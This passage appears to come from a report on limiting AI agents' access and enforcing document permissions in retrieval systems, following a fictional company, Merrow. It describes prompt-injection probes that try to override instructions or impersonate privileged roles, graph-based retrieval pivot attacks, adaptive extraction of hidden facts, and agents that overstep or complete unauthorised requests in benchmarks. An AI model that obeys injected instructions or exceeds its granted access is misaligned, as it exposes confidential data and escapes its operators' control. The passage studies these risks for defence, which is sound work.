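*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) uses a conventional solver, rather than the language model, to choose an agent's OAuth scopes. The agent submits a plan of tool calls, and the solver finds the set of scopes that covers them with the lowest total weight, where a scope weighs more if it permits more operations. The user approves any new scopes. MiniScope then checks each call and attaches the real credential itself, so the agent never holds it. This added 1% to 7% to running time. When Zhu and colleagues asked language models to choose the scopes instead, proprietary models scored 70% to 83% for optimality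 and open ones 20% to 34%. The solver can't prevent misuse within a scope that the user has approved.

### When no smallest set exists

MiniScope's solver returns one answer, but a task may have several equally good ones. Suppose Merrow's courier company offers programs two permissions. "Manage deliveries" lets a program read and cancel deliveries, while "Read account" lets it read deliveries, invoices and customers' addresses. The support agent only needs to read the status of one delivery, so either permission is enough. Neither contains the other, because the first adds the power to cancel and the second exposes more data, so which one counts as smaller depends on which of those risks worries Merrow more.

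Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, used the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish to measure how often a task has no unique smallest set of permissions. For each task, Xu found every sufficient set that contained no smaller sufficient set. There was no unique smallest set for 29.8% to 33.3% of tasks in Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to Microsoft's cloud services, and for 3.2% of Google tasks.

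One of the Google cases closely resembles the courier example. A program that reads project details in BigQuery, a data-analysis service, can use BigQuery's own permission, which covers 286 operations, 144 of which change something. Or it can use a general read-only permission that covers 565 operations, 61 of which, by Xu's count, change something. Microsoft rates its permissions from 1 to 4, but the ratings often don't show which permission to choose. Two alternative permissions for managing access grants are both rated 4, although one reaches 355 parts of the system and the other 11.

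Xu generated the tasks from the structure of the tables, so real agents may encounter the problem more or less often. The highest Microsoft figure is also based on only 24 tasks. But the choice between minimal options can matter a great deal. In 27.5% of distinct cases in the largest group of Microsoft tasks, the broadest minimal option allowed more than ten times as many operations as the narrowest.

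Xu also asked six leading models to choose from lists of sufficient permissions. They picked a minimal set 99.0% of the time but the narrowest one only 74.1% of the time. In 22.1% of decisions, another option was at least as good on all four of Xu's measures of risk and better on at least one. A test that checks only whether the agent's choice was minimal would miss these mistakes.

Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the access. The vendor can also remove the ambiguity by adding a narrower permission. Merrow can't add one for its courier, but it can for its own order system.

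### What tighter access costs

Many of these designs rely on a person to approve requests. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that users accepted about 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, so this doesn't prove that users were careless, but someone who almost always says yes has little reason to read the next prompt closely. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that approvals people click through can create an illusion of oversight.

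Anthropic responded by having a model-based classifier make many of these decisions. The classifier missed 17% of 52 selected actions in which an agent had overstepped. It may do better than a tired user, but it depends on a model's judgement, so it doesn't meet the fourth condition for an ordinary, controllable failure.

Approving groups of operations reduces the number of permission prompts. In Zhu and colleagues' simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope's confirmation rate ranged from 18% to 60% across types of user. Users could lower the rate further by choosing "always allow", but the agent would then keep the permission even when its current task didn't need it.

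Strict limits also make agents less useful. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 coding agents on 89 tasks, first with full access and then under a policy that restricted network connections, made most files read-only and removed administrator rights. The policy made seven of the tasks impossible, lowered success rates by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points and raised the average cost per task by 16% to 167%.

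These losses are probably larger than those that access fitted to each task would cause. The same policy applied to every task, and nobody told the agents about it, so they discovered each limit only when it blocked them. But Noyan's classifier did fit access to each task and still withheld something necessary from almost a quarter of them.

Restricting Merrow's support agent should take away very little of its ability to do legitimate work. Its tasks are predictable enough for fixed rules, and with a £200 threshold, staff see only the larger refunds and have a reason to read them. A general coding agent will lose more because its needs are harder to predict. But an organisation can still start with broad bans, such as a ban on deleting a production database, then gradually tighten the remaining permissions and count how many legitimate tasks each new limit blocks.

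## Why does an AI assistant return documents its user may not open?

Dana received the salary review from Merrow's other system, the staff assistant, so restricting the support agent's credentials would not have prevented this. The staff assistant only reads documents and answers questions, and Merrow wants it to search widely. It gave Dana the review because it searches a copy of Merrow's documents that lacks the originals' permissions.

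### How a salary file loses its permissions

Priya, Merrow's head of HR, writes a salary review for Leo, a warehouse manager, and saves it in the document system. The file's ACL includes only the three members of the HR team and Leo's manager. If Dana tries to open the file, the document system checks the list and denies access.

That night an indexing program collects the day's new files. It signs in with a service account that can read every document at Merrow, because the index has to hold anything that any employee might be entitled to find. The document system checks the service account's permission and releases each file, and nothing checks the file's ACL after that.

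The program cuts the text into chunks, one of which contains Leo's old salary, his new one and his position in pay band 4. It gets an embedding for each chunk and writes the embedding to the vector store with the chunk's text and the file's name. The ACL is attached to the file in the document system, so it reaches the store only if Merrow's engineers wrote code to copy it.

The next morning Dana asks how pay bands work, and the application queries the vector store with its own credential. The store ranks the chunks by similarity (the scores here are invented):

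| Chunk | Similarity to Dana's question | May Dana open the file? |
|---|---|---|
| Staff handbook, section on pay bands | 0.88 | Yes |
| Leo's salary review | 0.84 | No |
| Job descriptions for band 4 | 0.79 | Yes |
| Kettle supplier's contract | 0.31 | Yes |

The application passes the top three results to the model, which explains the pay bands and uses Leo's rise as an example. This is another example of Hardy's confused deputy, although nobody attacked the system.

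Many company systems begin as what *AGL-1* (2026), a proposal for governing corporate AI, calls "relevance engines", which find the text most similar to a question and pass it to a model. This works for a prototype built on the staff handbook, since everyone may read the handbook. Once somebody adds the HR folder, the same search can return HR files to employees who may not open them.

### Relevant and permitted

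Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, wrote down the condition that safe retrieval has to meet. The search may return only this set of documents:

{d ∈ D : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit}

Here D is the collection, d is a document in it, q is the query and u is the user. The threshold θ is the lowest relevance score that counts as a match, and P is the access policy, which determines whether a user may open a document. With θ at 0.75, Dana's question matches three chunks on relevance alone. Applying the policy removes Leo's review and leaves two.

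A stricter threshold cannot replace the policy. At 0.80, the search would drop the harmless job descriptions but keep the salary review, because salary files score well on questions about pay.

The condition also depends on whose identity is used for u. If Merrow's application searches as its service account, the policy check approves everything, so the application has to pass Dana's identity to the search.

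The system must also check permissions before the model receives any text. Arceo and Narsing assume that a model may reveal anything in its context, so they design the system to keep forbidden text out of it. Merrow could instead instruct the model to keep salaries confidential, but that would rely on the model's judgement and so fail the fourth condition for an ordinary, controllable failure. Engineers can apply the policy at several points in the search, with different trade-offs.

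### What happened with and without the check

Arceo and Narsing, of the software company Red Hat, tested the condition on an invented organisation with three tenants (finance, engineering and legal). Each tenant had 100 documents, and the documents overlapped somewhat in topic. The researchers ran the system in four configurations, with the permission check on or off and the loop that passes text between the model and its tools running either in the user's own program or on the server.

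Each configuration received 300 cross-tenant probes, such as a finance user's query for engineering documents. A probe counted as a leak if it returned any chunk the user had no right to see. Another 90 probes used prompt injection to try to override the system's instructions, impersonate a privileged role, exploit a supposed debugging mode or manipulate the context.

| Configuration | Cross-tenant probes that leaked | Injection probes that leaked |
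|---|---|---|
| No check, loop in the user's program | 98–100% | 72 of 90 |
| No check, loop on the server | 98–100% | 56 of 90 |
| Check, loop in the user's program | 0% | 0 of 90 |
| Check, loop on the server | 0% | 0 of 90 |

Without the permission check, the injection probes leaked less often than the plain questions. Arceo and Narsing attribute these leaks to normal relevance-based retrieval, so an attacker did not need prompt injection. With the check on, the search withheld the forbidden documents whatever the prompt contained. The model might still have followed an injected instruction, but it had no forbidden text to reveal.

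The check added about 19 milliseconds to each search. Contacting the sign-in server took about 14 of those, looking up the tenant's store took 5, and evaluating the policy took less than one. The model took three to seven seconds through OpenAI's service, or about 450 milliseconds on the researchers' own hardware, so few users would notice the delay.

Moving the loop to the server added more delay, about three seconds per request, but it protects against a user who tampers with the program on their own machine and calls an unchecked search directly. The check in the user's program also scored 0%, but only because the program called the right function every time.

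### What 300 synthetic documents can't show

The 98–100% figure applies when people ask for other tenants' documents. Dana asked an innocent question, and the experiment doesn't show how often such questions cause leaks. The rate also varies with the material. In a separate test with artificial embeddings, which Arceo and Narsing made very similar across tenants, unchecked retrieval leaked on 52% of queries. Still, both results show that ranking by relevance alone gives very little protection.

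The zeros need more caution because Arceo and Narsing assume that the sign-in system always identifies the right tenant and that every document has a correct owner label that never changes. Under those assumptions, any working filter scores zero, so the test mainly confirms that their code works as designed. Real permissions are more complicated. A file at Merrow might be open to two departments, one outside contractor and anyone with a certain link, and who should have access changes as people change jobs.

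*Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 118 studies of protections for RAG systems. It found that claims of zero leakage almost always depended on fragile assumptions, such as error-free permission data, and that researchers nearly always tested their own defences.

A test of this size can also miss a rare bug. Budigi and Sirigiri (2026), in *Beyond Similarity Search*, simulated a system whose application code filters results by tenant but contains typical programming mistakes. It leaked on 0.2% of 1,000 queries. That rate depends on the mistakes they chose to simulate, so it isn't an estimate for real systems. But if a filter leaked at random on one query in 500, a test with 300 queries would miss the leak about 55% of the time.

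### Ignored, stale and overbroad permissions

Leo's review could have reached Dana in other ways, and the answer would look the same in each case. Merrow can usually find the cause by having her try to open the original file.

| Fault | When Dana opens the original | Cause | What Merrow has to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored permissions | The document system refuses, as it always has | The search never checks the ACL | The search |
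| Stale permissions | The document system refuses, but used to let her in | The search checks an old copy of the ACL | The way changes reach the index |
| Oversharing | The file opens | The ACL admits too many people | The ACL itself |

Even a system that copies the ACL into its index can return documents the user may not open if that copy is out of date. Suppose Dana covers for someone in HR until Friday, and Priya removes her from the HR group that afternoon. If the indexing program doesn't refresh its copy of the permissions until Sunday night, Dana can still get salary reviews from the assistant all weekend, and she is unlikely to report it.

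The length of the gap depends on how the system copies changes. Budigi and Sirigiri measured an average of 3.54 milliseconds between updating a document's metadata (the descriptive fields stored with it) and updating its embedding, but they simulated both parts inside a single database. A company that copies permissions once a week has a gap of up to a week.

*AuthorityLens* (2026), which examines agents by the authority they hold, describes a sensible test for revocation. After an administrator removes a user's only permission to search, a new query must not return the document, while the index's contents and everyone else's permissions stay the same.

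Even a system that passes this test may still hold the text elsewhere. Dana's conversation from Thursday may contain a chunk of Leo's review, and Arceo and Narsing warn that such material stays in long conversations without the system rechecking permissions at each turn. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of how agents store information, similarly reports that deleted documents can persist in cached prompts and summaries.

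Restoring a backup can also bring back access that was withdrawn. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026) deals with withdrawing documents from a vector store, for example after someone has planted false ones. A snapshot can still contain a document after it has been purged from the live store, so operators must keep the record of its withdrawal and apply it again whenever they restore a copy. Presumably they must do the same when they revoke a person's access. If Merrow stores permissions alongside the chunks and restores Thursday's backup on Monday, the search will use permissions that still list Dana in the HR group.

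### Microsoft 365 Copilot and oversharing

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, searches a company's emails, chats and files, many of which are stored in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing system. *Microsoft Copilot Implementation To Dos in Late 2026* (Redmond, 2026) reports that more than 30 million people, about 6.75% of Microsoft 365's users, had paid Copilot licences by mid-2026.

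Copilot is designed to retrieve only what its user may already view, so it meets Arceo and Narsing's condition. The usual problem is that P(u, d) permits too much. If Merrow used Copilot and somebody had opened the HR site to the whole company, Copilot would show Leo's review to Dana even though every check had worked correctly.

Minasyan (2025), in *Mitigate Oversharing to Govern Microsoft 365 Copilot and Agents*, writing for Microsoft, attributes most oversharing inside companies to configuration rather than malice and lists five common patterns:

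- A site's privacy setting gives access to everyone in the organisation.
- The default sharing option is "everyone", so a person who shares a file without changing it shares it with all staff.
- Permission inheritance has broken, which means that the permissions on a file or folder no longer match those of the site that contains it.
- Someone has shared the material with "everyone except external users", a built-in group.
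- The site or file has no sensitivity label, a tag such as "Confidential" that triggers rules about access and sharing.

A missing label doesn't itself give anyone access, but it means the rules that might have limited the damage don't apply. Unneeded access also builds up over time. Schafer (2026), in *Why businesses need to revisit Microsoft 365 permissions before rolling out Copilot*, notes that access granted for a project often outlasts the project. Petri's *Copilot Didn’t Overshare Your Data. Your Permissions Did* describes an employee who changes jobs and keeps the old access "for a while".

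Petri's title blames the permissions rather than Copilot, and Microsoft's position is much the same. There is a good case for this, since the permissions were wrong before Copilot arrived and a determined employee could have found the files by hand, though few did. Redmond writes that when Microsoft announced Copilot in March 2023, its customers' permissions were "an unmanaged jungle" and much of their security came from obscurity. Michael Bargury of Zenity told John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, that companies had built their systems assuming enough friction would deter the overly curious. Petri describes a finance analyst who has always had access to a spreadsheet of bonuses but never looked for it. When she asks Copilot to summarise trends in pay, it uses the spreadsheet.

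Microsoft's *Assess and Remediate Data Oversharing for Copilot Readiness* says that Copilot does not give users extra access but makes existing access "far more visible and efficient", and it calls oversharing the largest data security risk in deploying the product. The fix is therefore to correct the permissions, and a company that turns Copilot on before doing so is choosing to expose files it has already shared too widely.

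How often this happens is hard to tell, because the available figures come from companies that sell remedies:

- Concentric AI, a data-security vendor, claims that 16% of business-critical data in the average Microsoft 365 customer's systems is overshared, as Petri reports.
- Syskit, which sells tools for managing Microsoft 365, surveyed 327 IT and security decision-makers in the US and UK. Schafer, whose own company works in the same market, reports that 76% had deployed or piloted AI tools on Microsoft 365 data and that 43% had thoroughly reviewed permissions first.
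- CoreView, another vendor of Microsoft 365 management tools, found that two-thirds of organisations had delayed or cancelled Copilot for fear of exposing confidential data, according to Palmer (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns*.

None of these figures measures how often Copilot gave someone a file that its owner would have wanted to withhold. The surveys record what managers say about their plans and worries. Concentric AI's 16% is closer to a measurement, but permission records show only who can open a file, so any such number depends on somebody's judgement of who the owner intended to have access. Bargury told John that Zenity had seen "many cases" of agents revealing material information to employees who should not have had it. That isn't a rate, and Zenity sells products that monitor agents.

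Microsoft gives administrators two quick ways to limit the exposure of an overshared site while they fix its permissions. Restricted Access Control replaces the site's permissions with a short list of people. Restricted Content Discovery hides the site from Copilot and from wider searches but leaves the permissions alone, so Dana could still open Leo's review if a colleague sent her the link. In November 2026 Microsoft also made generally available an assistant that lists overshared sites when an administrator asks for them, though someone at Merrow still has to decide who should have access to each one.

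### The Copilot fault CW1226324

Companies can also use labels to keep sensitive material out of Copilot's answers. An administrator writes a data loss prevention (DLP) policy, a rule about how software may handle certain data, to stop Copilot from processing anything labelled "Confidential". The person who wrote an email with that label can still open it in Outlook, but Copilot should not use it in an answer.

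In early 2026, a "code issue" allowed Copilot Chat to pick up labelled messages in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders. According to Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), customers first reported the problem on 21 January, and Microsoft issued advisory CW1226324 on 3 February. Other folders did not appear to be affected, though Turner, in *Microsoft Error Sees Confidential Emails Exposed to AI Tool Copilot*, notes that a sent message can contain a whole thread, including emails from other people. Microsoft was rolling out a fix by 10 February.

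Microsoft told ITPro, in *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". The published details support this, since Copilot was summarising people's own mailboxes for them, not showing one employee's emails to another. England's National Health Service, which had posted a notice about the problem for its staff, also said that the emails stayed with their creators and that no patient information had been exposed, GMX reported.

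Microsoft's reply addressed who may read an email, but customers had written a separate rule about what Copilot could process, and for some weeks Copilot did not follow it. Microsoft also said that its data protection policies "remained intact", which may be true of the settings, but the software did not enforce them in those two folders. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* (2026) noted that, as of mid-February, Microsoft had not said how many organisations the fault affected.

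For a company with overshared files, the label rule is a second barrier behind the ACL, and it is easy to test. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros describes a test run after Microsoft's fix had arrived. The tester sent a message labelled "Confidential" about an invented Project Bunny, then asked Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it had found a reference but couldn't disclose the contents. The same article points out that confidential messages routinely end up in Sent Items, so that folder was an obvious one for Microsoft to test before release.

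## How can retrieval enforce the source's permissions, and at what cost?

Merrow wants its staff assistant to give Dana passages only from files she may open. It clearly needs a permission check, since Arceo and Narsing's test system leaked on 98–100% of cross-tenant probes without one. Merrow's engineers still have to decide where in the search to put the check, which affects how quickly a loss of access takes effect and how often the assistant misses passages Dana may see. The check won't help with files that are shared too widely, because it can only apply the source's permissions as they are.

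### Where to put the check

Suppose the assistant needs five passages to answer Dana's question about pay bands. Before the search, the application could ask a permission service which documents Dana may open and send that list to the vector store with her question. The store then ranks only the chunks from those documents. *RAG Authorization*, from the documentation of the permission service OpenFGA, recommends this for users who can open relatively few documents. If Dana can open 80,000, the list becomes unwieldy. Merrow can instead label each chunk with the groups that may read it and send the names of Dana's groups with her question, so that the store skips chunks none of her groups may read.

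The application could also search everything and filter afterwards. The store returns the 20 chunks nearest to the question, and the application checks each one with the permission service and sends only the permitted ones to the model. OpenFGA calls this the most common approach. However, forbidden text leaves the vector store and may pass through a cache, another agent or a reranker (a second model that sorts the results) before the check. Liu and colleagues cite a study by Namboothiri in which fetching first and checking later exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of base queries. According to *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026), Namboothiri concludes that authorisation has to come before any learned component.

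A third option is to build a separate index for each group. Merrow would have one for HR, one for purchasing and one for files that all staff may read. The application looks up Dana's groups, searches only their indexes and merges the results by similarity. A file that three groups may read is stored three times.

Finally, the application can find candidate chunks by any of these methods, then check with the document system whether Dana may open each file now. A permission service, by contrast, may hold a copy of the permissions. Under OpenFGA's guide, the customer copies permissions for files kept in SharePoint or Google Drive into OpenFGA and keeps them in sync. Checking with the source avoids the syncing delay but adds requests to every search, and the assistant can't answer when the document system is down.

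The designs differ most when someone loses access:

| Design | Dana leaves the HR group | Priya closes one file to the HR group |
|---|---|---|
| Filter before or during the search | Takes effect at the next query, if the application looks up her current groups | Takes effect when the indexing program updates the labels on the file's chunks |
| Filter afterwards | Takes effect when the permission service receives the change | Takes effect when the permission service receives the change |
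| Separate indexes | Takes effect when the application stops sending her queries to the HR index | Takes effect when the indexing program deletes the file's chunks from the HR index |
| Check against the source | Takes effect at the next query | Takes effect at the next query |

Some vector stores only mark an embedding as deleted instead of erasing it. Liu and colleagues cite research in which such embeddings stayed in the index until the operator rebuilt it. Searches no longer return them, but someone with direct access to the stored embeddings could still reconstruct some of the text.

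Merrow can combine two designs by filtering the search with copied labels and then checking the five best chunks against the document system. An outdated label might hide a file that a colleague has just shared with Dana, but it couldn't reveal one she has lost access to.

### The arithmetic of filtering afterwards

Filtering afterwards works badly for people with narrow access. Suppose a new employee may read 2% of Merrow's chunks, and the store returns the 20 chunks most similar to his question. If relevance and permission are independent, each of the 20 has a 2% chance of being one he may read:

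- Expected number of permitted chunks: 20 × 0.02 = 0.4
- Chance of no permitted chunks: 0.98²⁰ ≈ 67%

Two times in three, the assistant has nothing to answer from, even if the store holds passages he may read that would answer the question. Since he may read only 2% of the chunks, the application has to fetch 250 (5 ÷ 0.02) to get five permitted ones on average. Fetching 250 gives about a 56% chance of getting at least five, and a 95% chance requires fetching about 455.

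OpenFGA suggests fetching two to three times as many candidates as the application needs. That is about right for someone who is allowed to read a third to a half of the collection. For the new employee, fetching 15 candidates to get five leaves a 74% chance of getting none they are allowed to read. OpenFGA warns that filtering after retrieval may discard many results for such users.

Relevance and permission are rarely independent. People mostly ask about their own work, so Dana's purchasing questions tend to match purchasing files, which she can read, and she gets more results than the formula predicts. Her question about pay bands returns fewer, because HR files she can't open take many of the top places. Chunks from one file also share its permissions, so a long confidential report that closely matches the question could fill all 20 places.

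### Trading storage for speed

Large vector stores usually avoid comparing a question with every embedding. Many use HNSW, an index that links each embedding to some of its neighbours. A search follows the links towards embeddings closer to the question and keeps a list of the best candidates so far. If the user isn't allowed to read most of what the search finds, the search has to keep a longer list to end up with enough permitted results.

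Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, estimate the cost of a search as:

cost = a × log(n) + b × λ × e + c

Here n is the number of embeddings in the index and e is the normal length of the candidate list, typically five to ten times the number of results wanted. The constants a, b and c depend on the system. λ is the number of embeddings in the index divided by the number the user may read, rounded up. For the new employee, λ is 50, so a list of 100 candidates has to grow to 5,000. Splitting an index in half barely changes log(n), so a smaller index saves time mainly when the user may read a higher share of its embeddings.

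An index for every user would bring λ down to 1, but it would store shared chunks many times. *HoneyBee* (Zhong, Lentz and colleagues, 2025) proposes a compromise based on roles, such as "HR officer", which are fewer than users and change less often. HoneyBee starts with one index that holds everything. It repeatedly moves roles out of the largest index into a new one, choosing the role that saves the most search time per unit of extra storage. It copies documents that roles in both indexes need, and stops when it reaches the storage limit.

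Zhong and colleagues tested it on a million rows of Wikipedia text, with 1,000 invented users and 100 roles. They compared it with one shared index whose results the database filters afterwards, and set both to a recall of 0.95, which means finding 95% of the best permitted matches. Storage is relative to the shared index:

| Structure of permissions | HoneyBee's speed | HoneyBee's storage | One index per role | One index per combination of roles |
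|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy, one role per user | 6 times as fast | 1.4× | 3.5× | 3.5× |
| Two levels of roles, up to three per user | Over twice as fast | 3× | 7× | 134× |
| Random | 1.3 times as fast | 1.9× | 3.8× | 74.9× |

HoneyBee helps most when permissions follow a clear hierarchy. When users held up to nine roles each, they could read 28.5% of the documents on average, and even searching a separate index for each role was hardly faster than filtering a shared index. Keeping one index per combination of roles took 408 times the storage.

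VEDA (Han and colleagues, May 2026) divides the data more finely than HoneyBee, which keeps everything a role may read in one index. VEDA starts from blocks of chunks that exactly the same set of roles may read. It can copy a block into another index, which uses storage but adds nothing forbidden, or merge two blocks, which saves storage but may make some users' searches go through forbidden chunks. It scans small blocks directly. For each query, VEDA first searches the indexes where the user may read everything, then the mixed ones. It lengthens the candidate list in the mixed indexes only if they might hold a closer match than those already found.

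VEDA searched 8.7 to 42.6 times faster than HoneyBee across three datasets and several storage limits. A simplified version was nearly as fast and divided a million embeddings in two to four seconds, compared with 77 to 1,339 seconds for the full version. VEDA also handles revocation better than a single large HNSW index, where removing many embeddings can break the links that searches follow and force a rebuild. In VEDA, the removal affects only some of the indexes.

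These comparisons have limits. Han and colleagues ran HoneyBee themselves, and the headline results give each query a single role. Zhong and colleagues paired random questions with random users and didn't model how the link between questions and permissions affects recall, so their results don't show what happens when someone asks about a subject whose files they mostly can't read. Han and colleagues also found that one shared index with filtering is more efficient for users who are allowed to read most of the collection.

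Merrow probably needs neither HoneyBee nor VEDA, because its search is already much faster than the model. If a user is allowed to read only 2,000 chunks, the store can compare the question with all of them and miss nothing. The two systems are more useful to a company that runs a very large shared store with many searches per second.

### Row-level rules in the database

Merrow's engineers also have to write the filter correctly. Budigi and Sirigiri's simulated application code leaked on 0.2% of 1,000 queries. They found no leaks when a single PostgreSQL database held the documents, embeddings and permissions and filtered them row by row.

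The difference is only two queries, which came from faults the researchers built in. The better argument for enforcing permissions in the database is that a rule there applies to all the code that uses the database. But Budigi and Sirigiri's printed query includes the tenant and user as ordinary search conditions, which a developer could leave out. PostgreSQL's row-level security avoids this by attaching the rule to the table.

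The single database was also faster. Filtering by tenant and category took a median of 0.46 milliseconds, compared with 1.77 when application code combined results from two tables. However, Budigi and Sirigiri didn't report recall. Zhong and colleagues class PostgreSQL's row-level security as filtering after the search, because the database runs the similarity search first and then removes the forbidden rows. The forbidden text never leaves the database, but a user with access to 2% of the chunks can get too few results.

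A filter on the first search also doesn't protect text that a later step fetches. Some systems follow the vector search with a lookup in a knowledge graph, which links chunks that mention the same person, company or product. Suppose Dana asks about the kettle supplier's contract, which she is allowed to read, and the contract names Leo as the delivery contact. The graph links Leo to every chunk that mentions him, including his salary review, which the lookup could then fetch for Dana.

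*Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG* (Thornton, 2026) measured this on 1,000 synthetic documents belonging to four tenants. The vector search was correctly filtered and leaked nothing by itself. With the graph added, 334 of 350 ordinary questions (95.4%) retrieved at least one forbidden item. The rate was 69.5% on emails from the energy company Enron and 8.5% on companies' annual reports, where fewer names connected the groups. Thornton assigned the Enron labels by department and keyword, so the Enron figure doesn't measure real breaches of confidence.

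Rechecking permissions on everything the graph returned eliminated the leaks in all three collections and added less than a millisecond. The check also removed the entries for shared people and companies, because they belonged to no tenant, and some might have been useful in an answer.

### Can a model do the filtering?

The checks described so far are deterministic, so the same user, file and rule always give the same result. But they need a label on every document, which some companies don't have. Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues (2025), in *ARBITER*, tried giving a language model a plain description of each role instead. The model judges whether someone in the user's role could legitimately ask the question, and later whether the draft answer is suitable for that role.

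ARBITER was tested on 603 descriptions of spells from the game Dungeons & Dragons, each open only to certain types of character, such as wizards or clerics. The correct response was to block 261 of the 389 queries and allow the rest. ARBITER was right 85% of the time with the best of four small models, compared with 91% for an ordinary filter that matched the user's role to the document's tags.

That gap understates the difference in leaks. The published precision and recall imply that ARBITER let through about 23 of the 261 forbidden requests, while the ordinary filter let through about five. Lorenzo and colleagues attribute the ordinary filter's leaks to the answering model, which had learned about the game in training. A model can't leak salary reviews this way if they were never in its training data.

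Other filters that infer permissions from language can depend on how the user words a question. Liu and colleagues cite a confidentiality filter whose recall fell to 74.35% when users left out the project's name.

Newer models do better on some tests. *DEPUTYBENCH* (November 2026) tested whether agents confirm that access is authorised before using it. One model, Astra, passed 86.1% of the time unaided, and with a checklist every model scored between 97.2% and 100% on tasks where access depended on authorisation. Results were less encouraging in *SudoBench* (November 2026), which gave models pairs of requests, one authorised and one not, along with information about who was allowed to do what. Grok 4.20 completed 79% of the authorised requests but refused only 32% of the unauthorised ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more cautious but completed only 60% of the authorised ones.

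Even at 97.2%, a check fails about once in 36 attempts. It also relies on the model's judgement, so it doesn't meet the fourth condition for an ordinary, controllable failure. *Authorization Before Retrieval* (2026) argues for keeping the access decision deterministic and outside the model, while using AI to help people write and review the rules. At Merrow, a model could suggest which old files look confidential, and Priya could decide who may read them.

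### Wrong and missing labels

A deterministic filter follows its labels even when they are wrong. Liu and colleagues took 192 documents from Wikipedia and scientific papers, removed the labels from 12.5% of them, and let the filter treat unlabelled documents as open. The model then copied protected passages word for word in 9.4% to 12.5% of cases, so most of the unlabelled documents seem to have leaked.

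Merrow can prevent this by hiding any chunk without a label, as Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults requires.

Wrong labels are harder to notice than missing ones. Liu and colleagues cite Thornton's work as evidence that filters on graph searches remain vulnerable when 5% to 10% of labels are randomly corrupted. Thornton, however, reports no leaks when up to 5% of the sensitivity labels were wrong. But that test did not corrupt the tenant labels, and Thornton credits the tenant check with most of the protection. The result is therefore little evidence about a company like Merrow, where the files that Dana may not read belong to the same tenant as she does.

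If Merrow's indexing program wrongly labelled Leo's salary review "all staff", filtering by that label would let Dana see it, whether the filter ran before or after the search. With separate indexes, the review would be in the one everybody can search. Only a check against the document system would catch the mistake. Merrow can also regularly compare a sample of labels with the original ACLs to look for such errors.

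### What document-level rules can't stop

Some permissions apply to only part of a document or database. Dana may need to see which warehouse each employee works in but not what they earn, and both facts may be in the same record. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) proposes separate checks on the person or thing a question is about, the business area it draws on, and the individual fields in the answer. If Dana asks for each warehouse's supplier costs and salaries, the system must also decide whether to refuse, answer the permitted part and explain what is missing, or ask her to narrow the question.

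If the assistant saves a summary of ten HR files as a new document, that document also needs an ACL. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* bases its rules for derived data on older research into provenance-based policy, in which access depends on where the data came from. Such a rule could limit the summary to people who may read all ten files.

A company may also want a model to use a document without revealing all of it. Liu and colleagues tested a guard that removes any run of eight words matching a protected source. It stopped all long word-for-word copying, but on one model, an attacker who could see each answer and adapt the next question recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts in three queries, up from 3.3% after the first.

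Document-level rules also can't stop a user from working out a secret from files she is allowed to read. Suppose Dana can open the warehouse budget, which gives the combined pay of its three managers as £126,000, and two old job adverts, which show that two of them earn £40,000 each. If she asks what Leo, the third manager, earns, the assistant can find all three files, subtract and answer £46,000 without retrieving his salary review, even though every permission check works correctly.

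In *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count reconstructing protected information as disclosure, just like releasing it directly. They also find that defence research has paid less attention than attack research to attacks that work across many queries, including gradual extraction. Such attacks were the focus of 31 of 64 attack studies, compared with 2 of 56 defence studies. Detecting them means looking at a user's queries together, since each may be harmless by itself. But Dana needs only one question, so Merrow would have to restrict the budget or remove the managers' combined pay from it.

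## Why are vector stores found open on the internet, and what do they reveal?

Merrow's permission checks protect Leo's salary review only if every search goes through the staff assistant. Because the vector store is open to the internet, a stranger can skip the assistant and query the store for the review directly.

### How a laptop database reaches the internet

The developer who set up the store first ran it on her laptop. She chose Chroma, an open-source vector store that starts with a single command. By default, Chroma's server listens on "localhost", an address that only programs on the same machine can reach. The server didn't require a password, but this posed little risk on the laptop.

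Then her colleagues wanted to try the assistant, so she rented a server from Merrow's hosting company and moved the store there. The assistant ran on another server, so it couldn't reach the store at localhost. Chroma Cookbook's *Running Chroma* gives the usual remedy of changing the host setting to 0.0.0.0, which makes the store listen on all of the machine's network connections. The guide describes this as exposing the store "on your local network", which is accurate in an office behind a firewall. But a rented server often has a public address, and with this setting anyone on the internet can reach the store unless a firewall blocks its port, the numbered channel on which it takes requests.

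She could also have exposed the store without touching that setting. Many developers run such software in Docker, which packages a program with everything it needs, and Chroma's standard Docker command publishes the store's port on the host machine. Chroma has also supplied a template for setting up a server on AWS, and it warned in an older version of its AWS guide that the resulting server "will run with no authentication".

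Strangers can find open vector stores through search engines such as Shodan, which continually record which machines on the internet answer on which ports. One request to an open store then returns a list of its collections, the named groups in which it keeps documents.

Other popular stores have similar defaults. The table shows the default settings of the self-hosted open-source versions, based on Qdrant's *Security & Access Control*, Weaviate's *Environment variables reference*, Milvus' *Authenticate User Access* and the four projects' standard installation commands.

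| Store | Authentication | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Chroma | None built in since version 1.0.0 | Localhost from the command line; the Docker command publishes port 8000 |
| Qdrant | None | All network connections |
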